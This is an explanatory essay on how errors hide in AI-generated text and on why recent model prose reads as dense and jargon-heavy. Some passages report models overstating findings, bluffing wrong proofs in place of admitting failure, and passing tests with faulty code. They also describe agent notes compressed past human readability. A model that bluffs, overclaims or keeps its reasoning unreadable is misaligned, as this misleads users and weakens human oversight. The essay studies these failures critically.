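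So far attackers have made little use of this. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and they were no quicker to register the ones Churilov had accidentally made public. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed, and after the experiment someone registered one of the invented names with malware.

Checking that a package exists does not always catch an invented name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small models running on a programmer's own computer already exist on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages uploaded to occupy the name. A careful programmer therefore also checks who maintains a package, how old it is and whether other projects use it.

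A correct name can also be mistaken for an invented one. Python code that says "import yaml" is correct, although the package that provides it is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted names like this as inventions, and 26 of the 127 names he first listed as common to all five models were correct import names. His rates fell by about a fifth when he fixed this and replaced some outdated lists.

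An invented function inside a real package is harder to spot by reading, because the package's name is real and the function usually has the name a sensible designer would have chosen. Running the code exposes most of these errors quickly, but Python raises the error only when the program reaches the line that calls the function. If that line handles a lost network connection, nobody may notice the error until the connection drops.

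### Conclusions wider than the evidence

Machine-written summaries can claim more than their sources support, and running a program will not reveal this kind of error. Suppose a paper states, "In 214 adults under 60 with mild hypertension, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 points over 12 weeks." A model summarises this as "The drug lowers blood pressure." The summary omits the age limit, the mildness of the condition, the size of the effect and its duration. It also turns the result of one trial into a general claim about the drug. A doctor treating an 80-year-old would need to know that the trial included only adults under 60, but somebody who sees only the summary cannot know that anything is missing.

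*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. The models included ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study compared the scope of each summary's conclusions with the scope of the original's, so a summary could fail even if all its numbers were correct. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

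Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is the most worrying part of the result because it suggests the problem is not simply a lack of ability. Training on human approval may well favour summaries that omit qualifications, since they are shorter and less dull. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering a model's temperature, so that it keeps more closely to its most probable words, and testing models specifically for overgeneralisation.

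All of these models are now old, so the 26% to 73% range may not apply to those of late 2026. When Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, while those that lasted mostly involved preference and judgment. Overgeneralising seems closer to the effects that lasted, so it may fade more slowly than invented references have.

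People also draw broader conclusions than their evidence supports. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that models gave no formal citations in any of 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request them, and concludes that citation hallucination seems to be "induced, not intrinsic". But a model that writes no citations cannot invent one, so the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models rarely cite anything formally unless asked. To notice this, a reader needs the original evidence and some sense of what would count against the claim, but hardly any knowledge of language models.

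### Missing and circular steps in proofs

In a proof, one bad step is enough, even if every other sentence is correct. The following proof is made up:

> Every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded. Let f be such a function. Around each point of the interval there is a small open interval on which f stays within 1 of its value at that point. These intervals cover (0,1). By a standard compactness argument, finitely many of them cover it. On each of those f is bounded, and the largest of finitely many bounds works for the whole of (0,1).

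The claim that every continuous function on the open interval (0,1) is bounded is false. The interval contains all the numbers between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1, and a function is bounded if its values stay within some fixed limit. The function 1/x is continuous on (0,1), but it equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x gets closer to 0.

The mistake is in the words "by a standard compactness argument". A set of numbers is compact if, whenever a collection of open intervals covers it, finitely many of them are enough to cover it. The proof is correct for the closed interval [0,1], which includes its endpoints and is compact. It fails for 1/x on the open interval (0,1), which is not compact. The small interval around a point p cannot extend further left than p/(1 + p), because there 1/x has already risen by 1, from 1/p to 1/p + 1. Every small interval therefore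 starts above 0, so any finite number of them leaves the numbers between 0 and the leftmost starting point uncovered.

This gap is easy to miss because the argument is standard. The version for [0,1] appears in analysis textbooks, and a student may half remember it and accept this one. A reader who knows the definition of compactness can find the error by checking whether (0,1) satisfies it. Other readers can still test the claim on a few familiar functions, and 1/x is one of the first most people would try.

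Circular steps are worse in one respect, because the conclusion may be true, and then no counterexample exists. A standard example is the use of L'Hôpital's rule to prove that (sin x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0. The rule replaces the top and bottom of the fraction with their rates of change, which gives (cos x)/1, and this does approach 1. But the usual proof that the rate of change of sin x is cos x relies on this same limit. To notice the circularity, a reader has to know how that earlier result is proved, and nothing on the page gives them a reason to check.

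*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorts failed proofs by the first error a checking program finds. One category covers steps that use a statement that isn't given, currently assumed or already proved, which includes circular steps in formal proofs. Another covers rules that do not fit the statements they are applied to. Grok-4, for instance, tried to apply the rule "if B then A; not A; therefore not B" to the statements "if B then A" and "not B". That is like arguing that because rain makes the street wet and it isn't raining, the street must be dry. Weaker models often made syntax errors as well, but the first errors of stronger models were more often logical, and a proof can contain logical errors even when its notation and typesetting are correct.

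*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) identifies similar problems in attempts at First Proof, a set of ten unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. The models wrote long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong in substance instead of admitting that they could not answer. The author's four types of failure include inventing a citation for the theorem that the proof needs and "premise smuggling", or assuming something that the problem does not grant. The compactness proof does something close to this, since it treats (0,1) as compact without stating that it is. Giving a model access to a library of papers should reduce invented citations, but the author argues that it does not address smuggled premises. The list is still useful as a guide to what to look for, although the evidence is slight, because the author tested the scheme on only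 eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far weaker model than those that now prove famous conjectures.

For each step of a proof in Lean, a model has to name a theorem from Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, or prove the step itself, or type "sorry" to mark it as missing. It cannot just write "by a standard argument". *MA-ProofBench* (2026) examined a sample of failed proofs in analysis by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most common errors were references to Mathlib theorems that do not exist or do not match, and proofs with parts left unfinished. On the harder problems Gemini mostly left proofs unfinished, in 80 of the sampled cases. These errors look like the formal equivalents of invented citations and skipped steps in prose, but Lean's checker flags both automatically.

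### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

One kind of error is an invalid method that happens to give the correct answer. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. A reader who checks only the first answer will find it right and may go on to use the method.

Mathematics contests that are graded only on the final answer don't test whether a model can justify it. By early 2025, models were doing impressively on one such contest, the American AIME. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) therefore tested 11 of the best reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and found that they had substantial difficulty producing rigorous ones.

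*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, lists success rates of 92.6% to 100% on four contests that require a final answer, and 35.1% and 66.7% on two sets of US olympiad problems. The olympiad problems are harder, so the difference does not measure how many right answers were reached through bad reasoning.

According to the news agency AFP, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their systems had earned full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. But most technical questions outside contests have no marking scheme for the reasoning. When developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, a correct number earns the same reward whether the model derived it properly or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

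Code can also give the right output for the wrong reason, as did the faulty program in Wen and colleagues' experiment that passed all its evaluator's tests. A function meant to find the largest number in a list may instead return the last one, and it will pass any test in which the list is sorted in ascending order. As with the fraction, a reader can catch the error by applying the method to a second case whose answer is already known, preferably one that differs from the first in a way that could expose the fault. This takes less expertise than following the reasoning line by line, but the reader must first suspect that a right answer was reached the wrong way.

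### Symbols that change meaning

An error in a single symbol can be serious. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error. An error is even harder to see when a symbol is correct on every line but stands for different things on different lines.

Here is a made-up example about merge sort, a method that sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and then merging the two. Let T(n) be the number of steps it needs for n items. Merging takes n steps, so T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n. An explanation might continue:

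> We show that T(n) is at most a constant times n. Suppose this holds for lists of half the length, so that T(n/2) ≤ c × n/2. Then T(n) ≤ 2 × c × n/2 + n = (c + 1)n. Since c + 1 is also a constant, T(n) is at most a constant times n, as required.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion is wrong because the constant was c for lists of length n/2 and has become c + 1 for lists of length n. It grows by 1 every time the list doubles in length, so for a list of a million items, which takes about twenty doublings, it grows by about 20. Calling it a "constant" makes this growth easy to miss. Merge sort actually takes about n × log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n.

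Mathematicians often reuse a letter for a changing constant, which is harmless in many arguments because the constant changes only a fixed number of times. To catch the error, a reader has to know that the step will be repeated and that the number of repetitions depends on n. Trying small numbers also helps. If sorting one item takes 1 step, the formula gives 4 steps for two items, 12 for four and 32 for eight. Dividing by the length of the list gives 2, 3 and 4, so the number of steps per item is not constant.

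## Why recent AI prose is dense and full of jargon

Readers can only look for errors in text they can follow, and during 2026 many people complained that AI-generated text had become hard to follow. Many of these complaints came from programmers who use coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), Vicki Boykis reports still being able to read the code but no longer understanding the titles and descriptions of code changes.

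### "Claudish"

People nicknamed this style "Claudish" after Anthropic's Claude, although other coding agents use it too. The developer who writes slhck.info thinks Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, coined the word. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, built an online Claudish translator that has had over a million views on X. In the university's *Q and A with the Experts*, he describes the style as compact technical vocabulary in very short statements about fairly complicated relationships.

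Deng's examples include "gated on" and "load-bearing". A task is gated on another if it cannot start until the other ends, and a part of a program is load-bearing if other parts depend on it. So "the release is gated on the load-bearing migration" (a made-up example) means "we cannot release the new version until we move the data to the new database, because other changes depend on the move".

When Deng looked more closely, he found that many of the words were established terms from technical fields he knew less well. A model trained on text from every field can draw on all their vocabularies, but no reader knows them all. Readers can also misunderstand a word they do know. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* describes a popular Reddit thread about Claude's wording, where the examples include "clique" for "group". In the mathematics of networks, a clique is a set of points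 that all connect directly to one another. A programmer might read "a clique of services" to mean that every service connects directly to every other, when it was only meant as "a group of services".

Here are three real examples with plainer versions. The sentence about studies comes from slhck.info. The other two come from coding sessions with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, recorded in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026).

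| Dense version | Plainer version |
|---|---|
| "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link" | Put a time limit on the code that starts and ends each study, so that a study that freezes cannot break the link that opens it. |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I ran every test of the program's behaviour on the original code, and they all failed, as they should. |
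| "Fixed absolute dotfile backup path handling" | Fixed a bug in how the program backs up hidden settings files when it has their full location. |

The sentence about the tests reports good news, because a test meant to catch a bug should fail on the code that contains it. But a reader who does not know that testing tools show failures in red may take it for a warning. The plain version of the sentence about studies is partly a guess, because "cap" might mean a limit on time or on the number of attempts, and only someone who knows the program can tell which. Readers new to the project may not realise that the sentence is ambiguous, because they expect not to understand all of it.

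Rewriting individual sentences does not always help. When the developer at slhck.info asked for a corrected second version of a report, Claude tended to write for someone who had studied the first. It wrote in one heading that "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated", which meant nothing to anyone who had not seen the original statement. The developer suspects that this habit comes from training on code, where colleagues often need a description of what has changed.

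### What makes the sentences hard

Clark and colleagues measured grammatical features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading. Most of these features also save words.

| Feature | Example from a model | Plainer wording | Why it slows readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | behaviour that the old code never reached | The object comes before its subject and verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
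| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar | The reader has to revise the word's role in the sentence |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes an issue | Readers use whether the subject is alive as a clue to the sentence's structure |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror films | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
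| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | You won't learn any chords while the guitar sits in the corner | The reader has to remember "guitar" until the verb "teaches" arrives |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | confirmed that the test failed | Readers spend longer on words they could not predict |

The newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" shows how stacked nouns can mislead. The squad helped someone bitten by a dog, but a reader can take "bite" as a verb and think the squad helped a dog bite someone. In "absolute dotfile backup path handling", the reader has to work out that "absolute" describes "path", three words later.

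The researchers collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve of the models each held ten conversations on topics such as getting a first dog. The nine leading models also each worked on bugs in five real programs, and each of the 14 wrote 70 essays on school assignments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the conversations and coding sessions. The researchers analysed only the final message of each turn in the coding sessions, so the results cover text addressed to the user but not the notes an agent writes between steps.

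### Comparisons with people and paraphrases

Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with human text, using film and television subtitles as a stand-in for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine leading models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. In conversation, most of the models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, strung more nouns together and used more clauses without "that".

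These comparisons are weaker than they sound. For the two features on which all nine models exceeded people, the only human figures came from the essays, which were written by students in grades 6 to 12. An experienced adult writer probably uses more unusual word combinations than a 12-year-old. Subtitles are also an imperfect match for chat, because they record speech and have to fit on a screen.

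The second comparison avoids this problem by matching each sentence with a reworded version of itself. The researchers used software to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. For example, "this asymmetry bites" might come back as "this asymmetry causes problems". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have made the same point in a more ordinary way.

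Rare word pairs became less common after the round trip for almost every leading model in chat, coding and essays. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly followed the same pattern. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests the models tend to leave out the optional word. Stacked nouns and long dependencies became less common in chat and coding, but mostly not in essays.

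Translating a lively human writer's prose into Japanese and back would presumably also remove some of its character, so a drop does not by itself show that a text is abnormal. The small models provide a partial control. The round trip changed the word pairs of the Llama models and the basic version of Olmo little, if at all, so the translation software is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

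### Training for right answers

Clark and colleagues think the cause is training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a person could follow the accompanying text. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, which favours using fewer words. The researchers suggest that these pressures together increase information density, the amount of content per word.

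People talking to each other tend to avoid this density by spreading information fairly evenly. For example, they are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which gives the listener a little more time. Training on human feedback is a less likely cause of AI's dense prose, because earlier research found that it rewards longer answers.

Olmo's developers release versions with different kinds of training, and comparing them gives some support for the theory. The difference between the model's sentences and their paraphrases was smallest for the version trained mainly on text prediction, larger for the version that follows instructions, and largest for the one that reasons before answering, where it was as large as in the leading models. But the versions also differ in ways other than how often a program checked their answers, so the comparison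 cannot isolate the cause.

The style may also get worse as a piece of work gets longer. Most of the features changed less under translation in the essays, which each model wrote in a single reply, than in the chats and coding sessions. The developer at slhck.info finds that Claude's prose gets worse after long stretches of reasoning and running commands. *An Anatomy of AI Criticism* (Potash, 2026) describes asking Claude to write a whole book and seeing its prose become abstract and full of jargon as the text grew. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the task, since an essay also calls for a different style from a bug report.

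During a long task, an agent is often the main reader of its own notes, and it may not need them in ordinary English. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) starts from that idea and describes BabelTele, a compression method that gives up human readability to fit more information into text meant for another model. Wording that works well in an agent's notes could turn up in its messages to the user, though nobody has shown that this is how Claudish arose.

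Training on verifiable rewards probably does not fully explain the dense style, because the main AI companies all use it and their models still write differently. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) finds that GPT-5 and the open model Gemma 4 write more normally than Claude, and concludes that Anthropic must have given Claude its voice at least partly on purpose. The blogger also finds Anthropic's own essays easy to read. These are one reader's impressions, but Clark and colleagues' measurements also vary substantially between model families.

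### Rewarding a small model for brevity

To see whether pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward for each sentence was

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

where correctness is 1 for an accurate, properly formatted sentence and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty for length. Suppose λ is 0.01. "She knew that the answer was wrong." has eight tokens, counting the full stop, so it earns 0.92. Without "that" it has seven and earns 0.93.

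Such a small difference matters because the training compares the model's sentences with each other. For each description, the model writes 16 sentences, and the training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Once all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so the training keeps favouring the shorter ones.

The researchers also varied a second penalty, β, for drifting away from the original model's habits. In theory, if the short version saves Δ tokens, training should multiply the odds of the model choosing it by

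e^(λΔ/β)

With β = 0.04 and one token saved, a λ of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the short version by about 1.3, so a model that began using each version half the time would end up using the short one 56% of the time. A λ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12, which raises the share to 92%. If β is 0, the formula sets no limit on the preference, which can keep growing as long as training continues.

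The results broadly followed this pattern. With the drift penalty, the model's preference for short versions rose gradually as λ increased. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions where it had been given the choice during training. People, by contrast, choose between the versions according to context. The researchers had never told the model to be concise or mentioned that it could leave out "that".

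When training had neither penalty but still rewarded correct answers that a program could check, the model's preference for the short version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting conditions. The experiment therefore supports the idea that pressure for brevity makes prose denser, but it does not show that these rewards do so on their own.

The habit also spread only a short way beyond the training examples. The model began to leave out "that" in constructions it had not practised, such as "was sure the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so we could follow along". Clark and colleagues then tried four unrelated choices:

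| Short version | Long version | Did training increase the short version? |
|---|---|---|
| noticed the old house's roof | noticed the roof of the old house | Yes, but only without the drift penalty |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | The model already nearly always used it |

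The model seems mainly to have learned to leave out "that". If it had learned a general preference for brevity, the two choices that did not change should have been among the first to change, because they usually save two tokens each, more than dropping "that" does.

This result is only weak evidence about the prose of Claude or GPT. The small model wrote single sentences under an explicit length penalty, and the experiment did not test whether such a penalty produces new jargon, stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs. Clark and colleagues say the ideal test would follow frontier models through their later training, which was not feasible for them.

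They also did not ask anyone to read the text. They infer that it is difficult from earlier experiments with other sentences, and how difficult it is may depend on the reader. Deng finds that people who learn the style can understand an agent's output immediately. A programmer who tests code every day may read "verified red" faster than the plain version, while a new colleague may have to ask what it means.

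### Predicted reading times

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the effect on readers. They used recordings of readers' eye movements to train a program, RoBERTa-RT, to predict how long people look at each word. On texts not used in training, its estimates of the average time per word were off by about 15 or 16 milliseconds, or 8%.

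They then asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 human-written news articles in its own words while keeping all the facts. It refused four because of sensitive content, which left 496 pairs. On average, the rewrites needed slightly more time per word but slightly less in total.

| Average per article | Human original | Machine rewrite | Average change within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.66% |
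| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.57% |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.19% |

A reader would save about a second and a half on a two-minute article, so neither version has much of an advantage. The difference in time per word, 3.5 milliseconds, is also much smaller than the program's typical error. Averaging over 496 pairs cancels out random errors, but it would not remove a consistent error on machine-written text. The program could make such an error because it learned from people reading human writing, including *Guardian* articles and an Agatha Christie novel.

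The more the model shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise. Cekini and colleagues see a trade-off between brevity and effort, but part of the rise could come from removing short words that take little time to read. For example, if readers spend 150 milliseconds on each "the" or "that" and 300 on every other word, "the book that the professor wrote" takes 1,350 milliseconds, or 225 per word. Removing "that" cuts the total to 1,200 but raises the average to 240, even if no remaining word has become harder to read. Time per word is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when one version has fewer short words.

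Vocabulary probably explains some of the rise as well. The machine's words were 6% longer on average and less common in English, and its text was less repetitive. Its words were also easier to predict from what came before, which should speed up reading. Clark and colleagues found that models use unpredictable word combinations, but they looked at short runs of two or three words, mostly in conversations and coding sessions, while Cekini and colleagues measured predictability with a language model that takes account of the preceding text. An uncommon word can be easy to predict in context, as "defendant" is in a report of a trial.

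Dense prose may do more harm in technical writing than in news articles, which contain few undefined terms. The prompt for the articles also asked the model to write naturally. A programmer who meets "study-lifecycle handlers" in a description of a code change may have to search the code to find out what that means, which takes far longer than a few extra milliseconds per word.

### Models that write more plainly

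Anthropic seems to have taken the complaints seriously. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, reports that the company acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated and promised that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, would do better. Six days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) claimed that both 5.5 models write more clearly than the previous generation.

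Clark and colleagues' data support the claim for Opus 5.5. It scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures of difficulty in each of chat, coding and essays. In eight of these comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls the model a major step up in performance, so a more capable model doesn't have to write denser prose. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that readability is a choice developers make in training. That is probably right, but the measurements show only that Opus 5.5 uses fewer difficult constructions. A reader can still get lost in simple sentences that leave out context.

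Models can also make dense human writing easier to read. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) uses expert-written summaries of influential computer science papers, each about 150 words long. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, simplified them for non-specialists. People from other scientific and technical fields then compared the two versions, which were shown in no fixed order.

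They found the machine's simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments, and its sentence structure simpler in 70. They most often marked stacked nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms as difficult, which are much the same things that people complain about in Claudish. They thought the simplified version sounded more natural 36 times and the original 14 times, and saw no difference in the other 42.

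These were opinions about clarity, not tests of understanding, and a reader can find a summary clear while misunderstanding it. Some of the simplifications also changed the meaning. One summary described a system that used "an arbitrary threshold" to separate good translations from bad ones. GPT-4o-mini changed this to "a chosen limit", which no longer tells the reader that the researchers had no strong reason for the value they picked. In another summary, "computational lexicon" became "computer-based dictionary", and a computer scientist who later edited the text restored the original term.

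The model did better with "NP-hard", which describes problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. It wrote that finding an exact solution was "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)". The explanation is vague, but it gives a newcomer the general idea, and keeping the technical term lets a specialist see the exact claim.

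## Whether sophisticated language still signals good work

Readers who struggle with a dense text may decide that the writer explains badly, or that the writer understands something they don't. Psychologists found both reactions in experiments done before ChatGPT, when impressive wording still took some effort. More recently, researchers have compared the wording of scientific papers with how well they did in peer review.

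### Experiments on impressive wording

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) describes moving from pure mathematics to social science and suspecting that people there were too much in awe of equations. To test this, he asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read two real abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He chose one of them at random and added a final sentence with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

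| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average change in rating with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The average gain of 4.7 points is small next to the differences between individual readers, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The equation produced no gain among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also reports no effect among medical graduates, but there were only 16 of them, too few to tell. Having read a lot of research did not protect readers from the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

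In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues had run a similar test, adding irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of their examples, the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants saw a version that also cited brain scans and attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. Those details don't improve the explanation, since every mental habit involves some part of the brain.

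Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the novices and students found bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned brain scans. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when these mentioned brain scans.

The effect has held up but is modest. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect on laypeople. In their own online experiment with 430 people, the neuroscience again helped mostly among those with less expertise. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but by surprisingly little. The audience and the example also matter. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The good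 explanation averaged 0.83 without brain scans and 0.28 with them, while the bad one stayed close to zero either way.

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) measured how profound people found meaningless sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The sentences came from websites that string buzzwords together at random, much as SCIgen does with computer science. On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), 279 students gave ten such sentences an average of 2.6, and about a quarter of the students averaged above 3. In a later experiment, 114 adults gave an average of 2.72 to a mix of similar sentences and vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, 3.05 to well-known types of motivational quotation, and 1.44 to mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". People who did better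 on reasoning problems found the empty sentences less profound but rated the quotations about the same as everyone else did.

Those averages probably overstate how easily nonsense impresses people. Participants were told to think about what each sentence might mean, and the scale had no option for "this means nothing".

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that most undergraduates admitted to choosing complicated words to seem intelligent, but in three experiments readers judged writers of more complex texts to be less intelligent. According to Neatorama's *The consequence of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (2009), Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to replace simple words in writing samples with showy ones, then had 71 students assess both versions.

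### Why the results point in opposite directions

These findings are consistent if impressive wording helps a writer only when readers cannot tell that it is unnecessary. Students can see that "utilise" adds nothing to "use". Most of Eriksson's humanities graduates probably could not tell that the equation added nothing, although he did not test whether mathematical training made the difference. Weisberg's experts could recognise that the reference to the frontal lobe was unnecessary, and they reacted to it much as Oppenheimer's students did to needlessly long words.

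The experiments also differed in how they changed the texts. Replacing words using a thesaurus makes every sentence harder to read, while an added equation or sentence about brain scans looks like extra evidence and leaves the rest of the text as clear as before. Readers seem to like additions in general. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations and explanations that gave a phenomenon an empty label. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* also found that people were more satisfied by longer explanations. But Väth and colleagues point to several studies in which length did not fully account for the appeal of neuroscience.

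Finally, participants were asked different questions. Oppenheimer asked about the author's intelligence, Eriksson about the quality of the research, and Pennycook about profundity. A reader can easily think that a text is deep and that its author is pompous. None of these experiments varied the reader's expertise, the type of wording and the question together, so this explanation of the conflicting results is still untested.

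Newcomers may be most at risk from dense AI-generated prose. They may take a phrase like "load-bearing migration" as a sign that the writer knows the system well, while an experienced programmer may find it irritating.

### Complex writing and publication

Even though style can fool readers in an experiment, it can still be a useful guide to quality in practice if authors who use sophisticated language usually do better research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN and 221,000 from bioRxiv.

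Nobody has a record of which authors used a language model, so the researchers inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. If the wording of a later abstract was similar enough to the rewrites, they classed the paper as model-assisted. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such paper onwards. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing quickly anyway.

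After authors adopted a language model, the number of papers they posted rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not adopted one. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This pattern makes sense if models save the most time for people who write in a second language.

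To measure how complex the writing was, Kusumegi and colleagues used the Flesch reading ease score, a formula from 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means the text is easier to read. "We used the data to test the model" has eight words and 10 syllables, so it scores about 93. "We utilised the data to evaluate the model" means nearly the same thing and also has eight words, but it has 15 syllables and scores about 40. The researchers reversed the sign so that a higher number meant more complex writing, then checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024.

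Model-assisted papers had more complex writing on average in all three archives. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of model use, but with a lower chance among model-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared with two measures of complexity, syllables per word and the use of clauses such as "revealing a new pattern", and with a count of promotional language.

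### Other explanations for the reversal

Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, because a preprint from January 2023 had almost 18 months to get through peer review, while one from May 2024 had about a month. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for each preprint's month and field. They also looked at all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that releases its referees' reports even for rejected papers. The reversal appeared in the referees' scores too, so differences in waiting time cannot fully explain it.

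However, the reversal may partly reflect the referees' taste in prose. If some of them had learned to recognise chatbot wording and disliked it, they would have given lower scores to the papers with the most of it, even when the research was sound.

Another problem is that the method of detecting model use almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, as the researchers acknowledge. The papers it labels as model-assisted therefore overrepresent people who left the model's wording alone, and the most elaborate writing in that group may come from those who edited least. People who are careless about the text may also be careless about the experiments, so carelessness could explain both the complex wording and the weaker papers.

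Weaker researchers may also be more eager to use these tools. That alone could make model-assisted papers weaker as a group, but it would not explain why their success fell as the writing became more complex. This explanation would work only if weaker researchers also relied on the model more heavily or asked it for more elaborate prose. That is plausible, and the study cannot rule it out. Its claim that complex model-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions" therefore goes further than its evidence.

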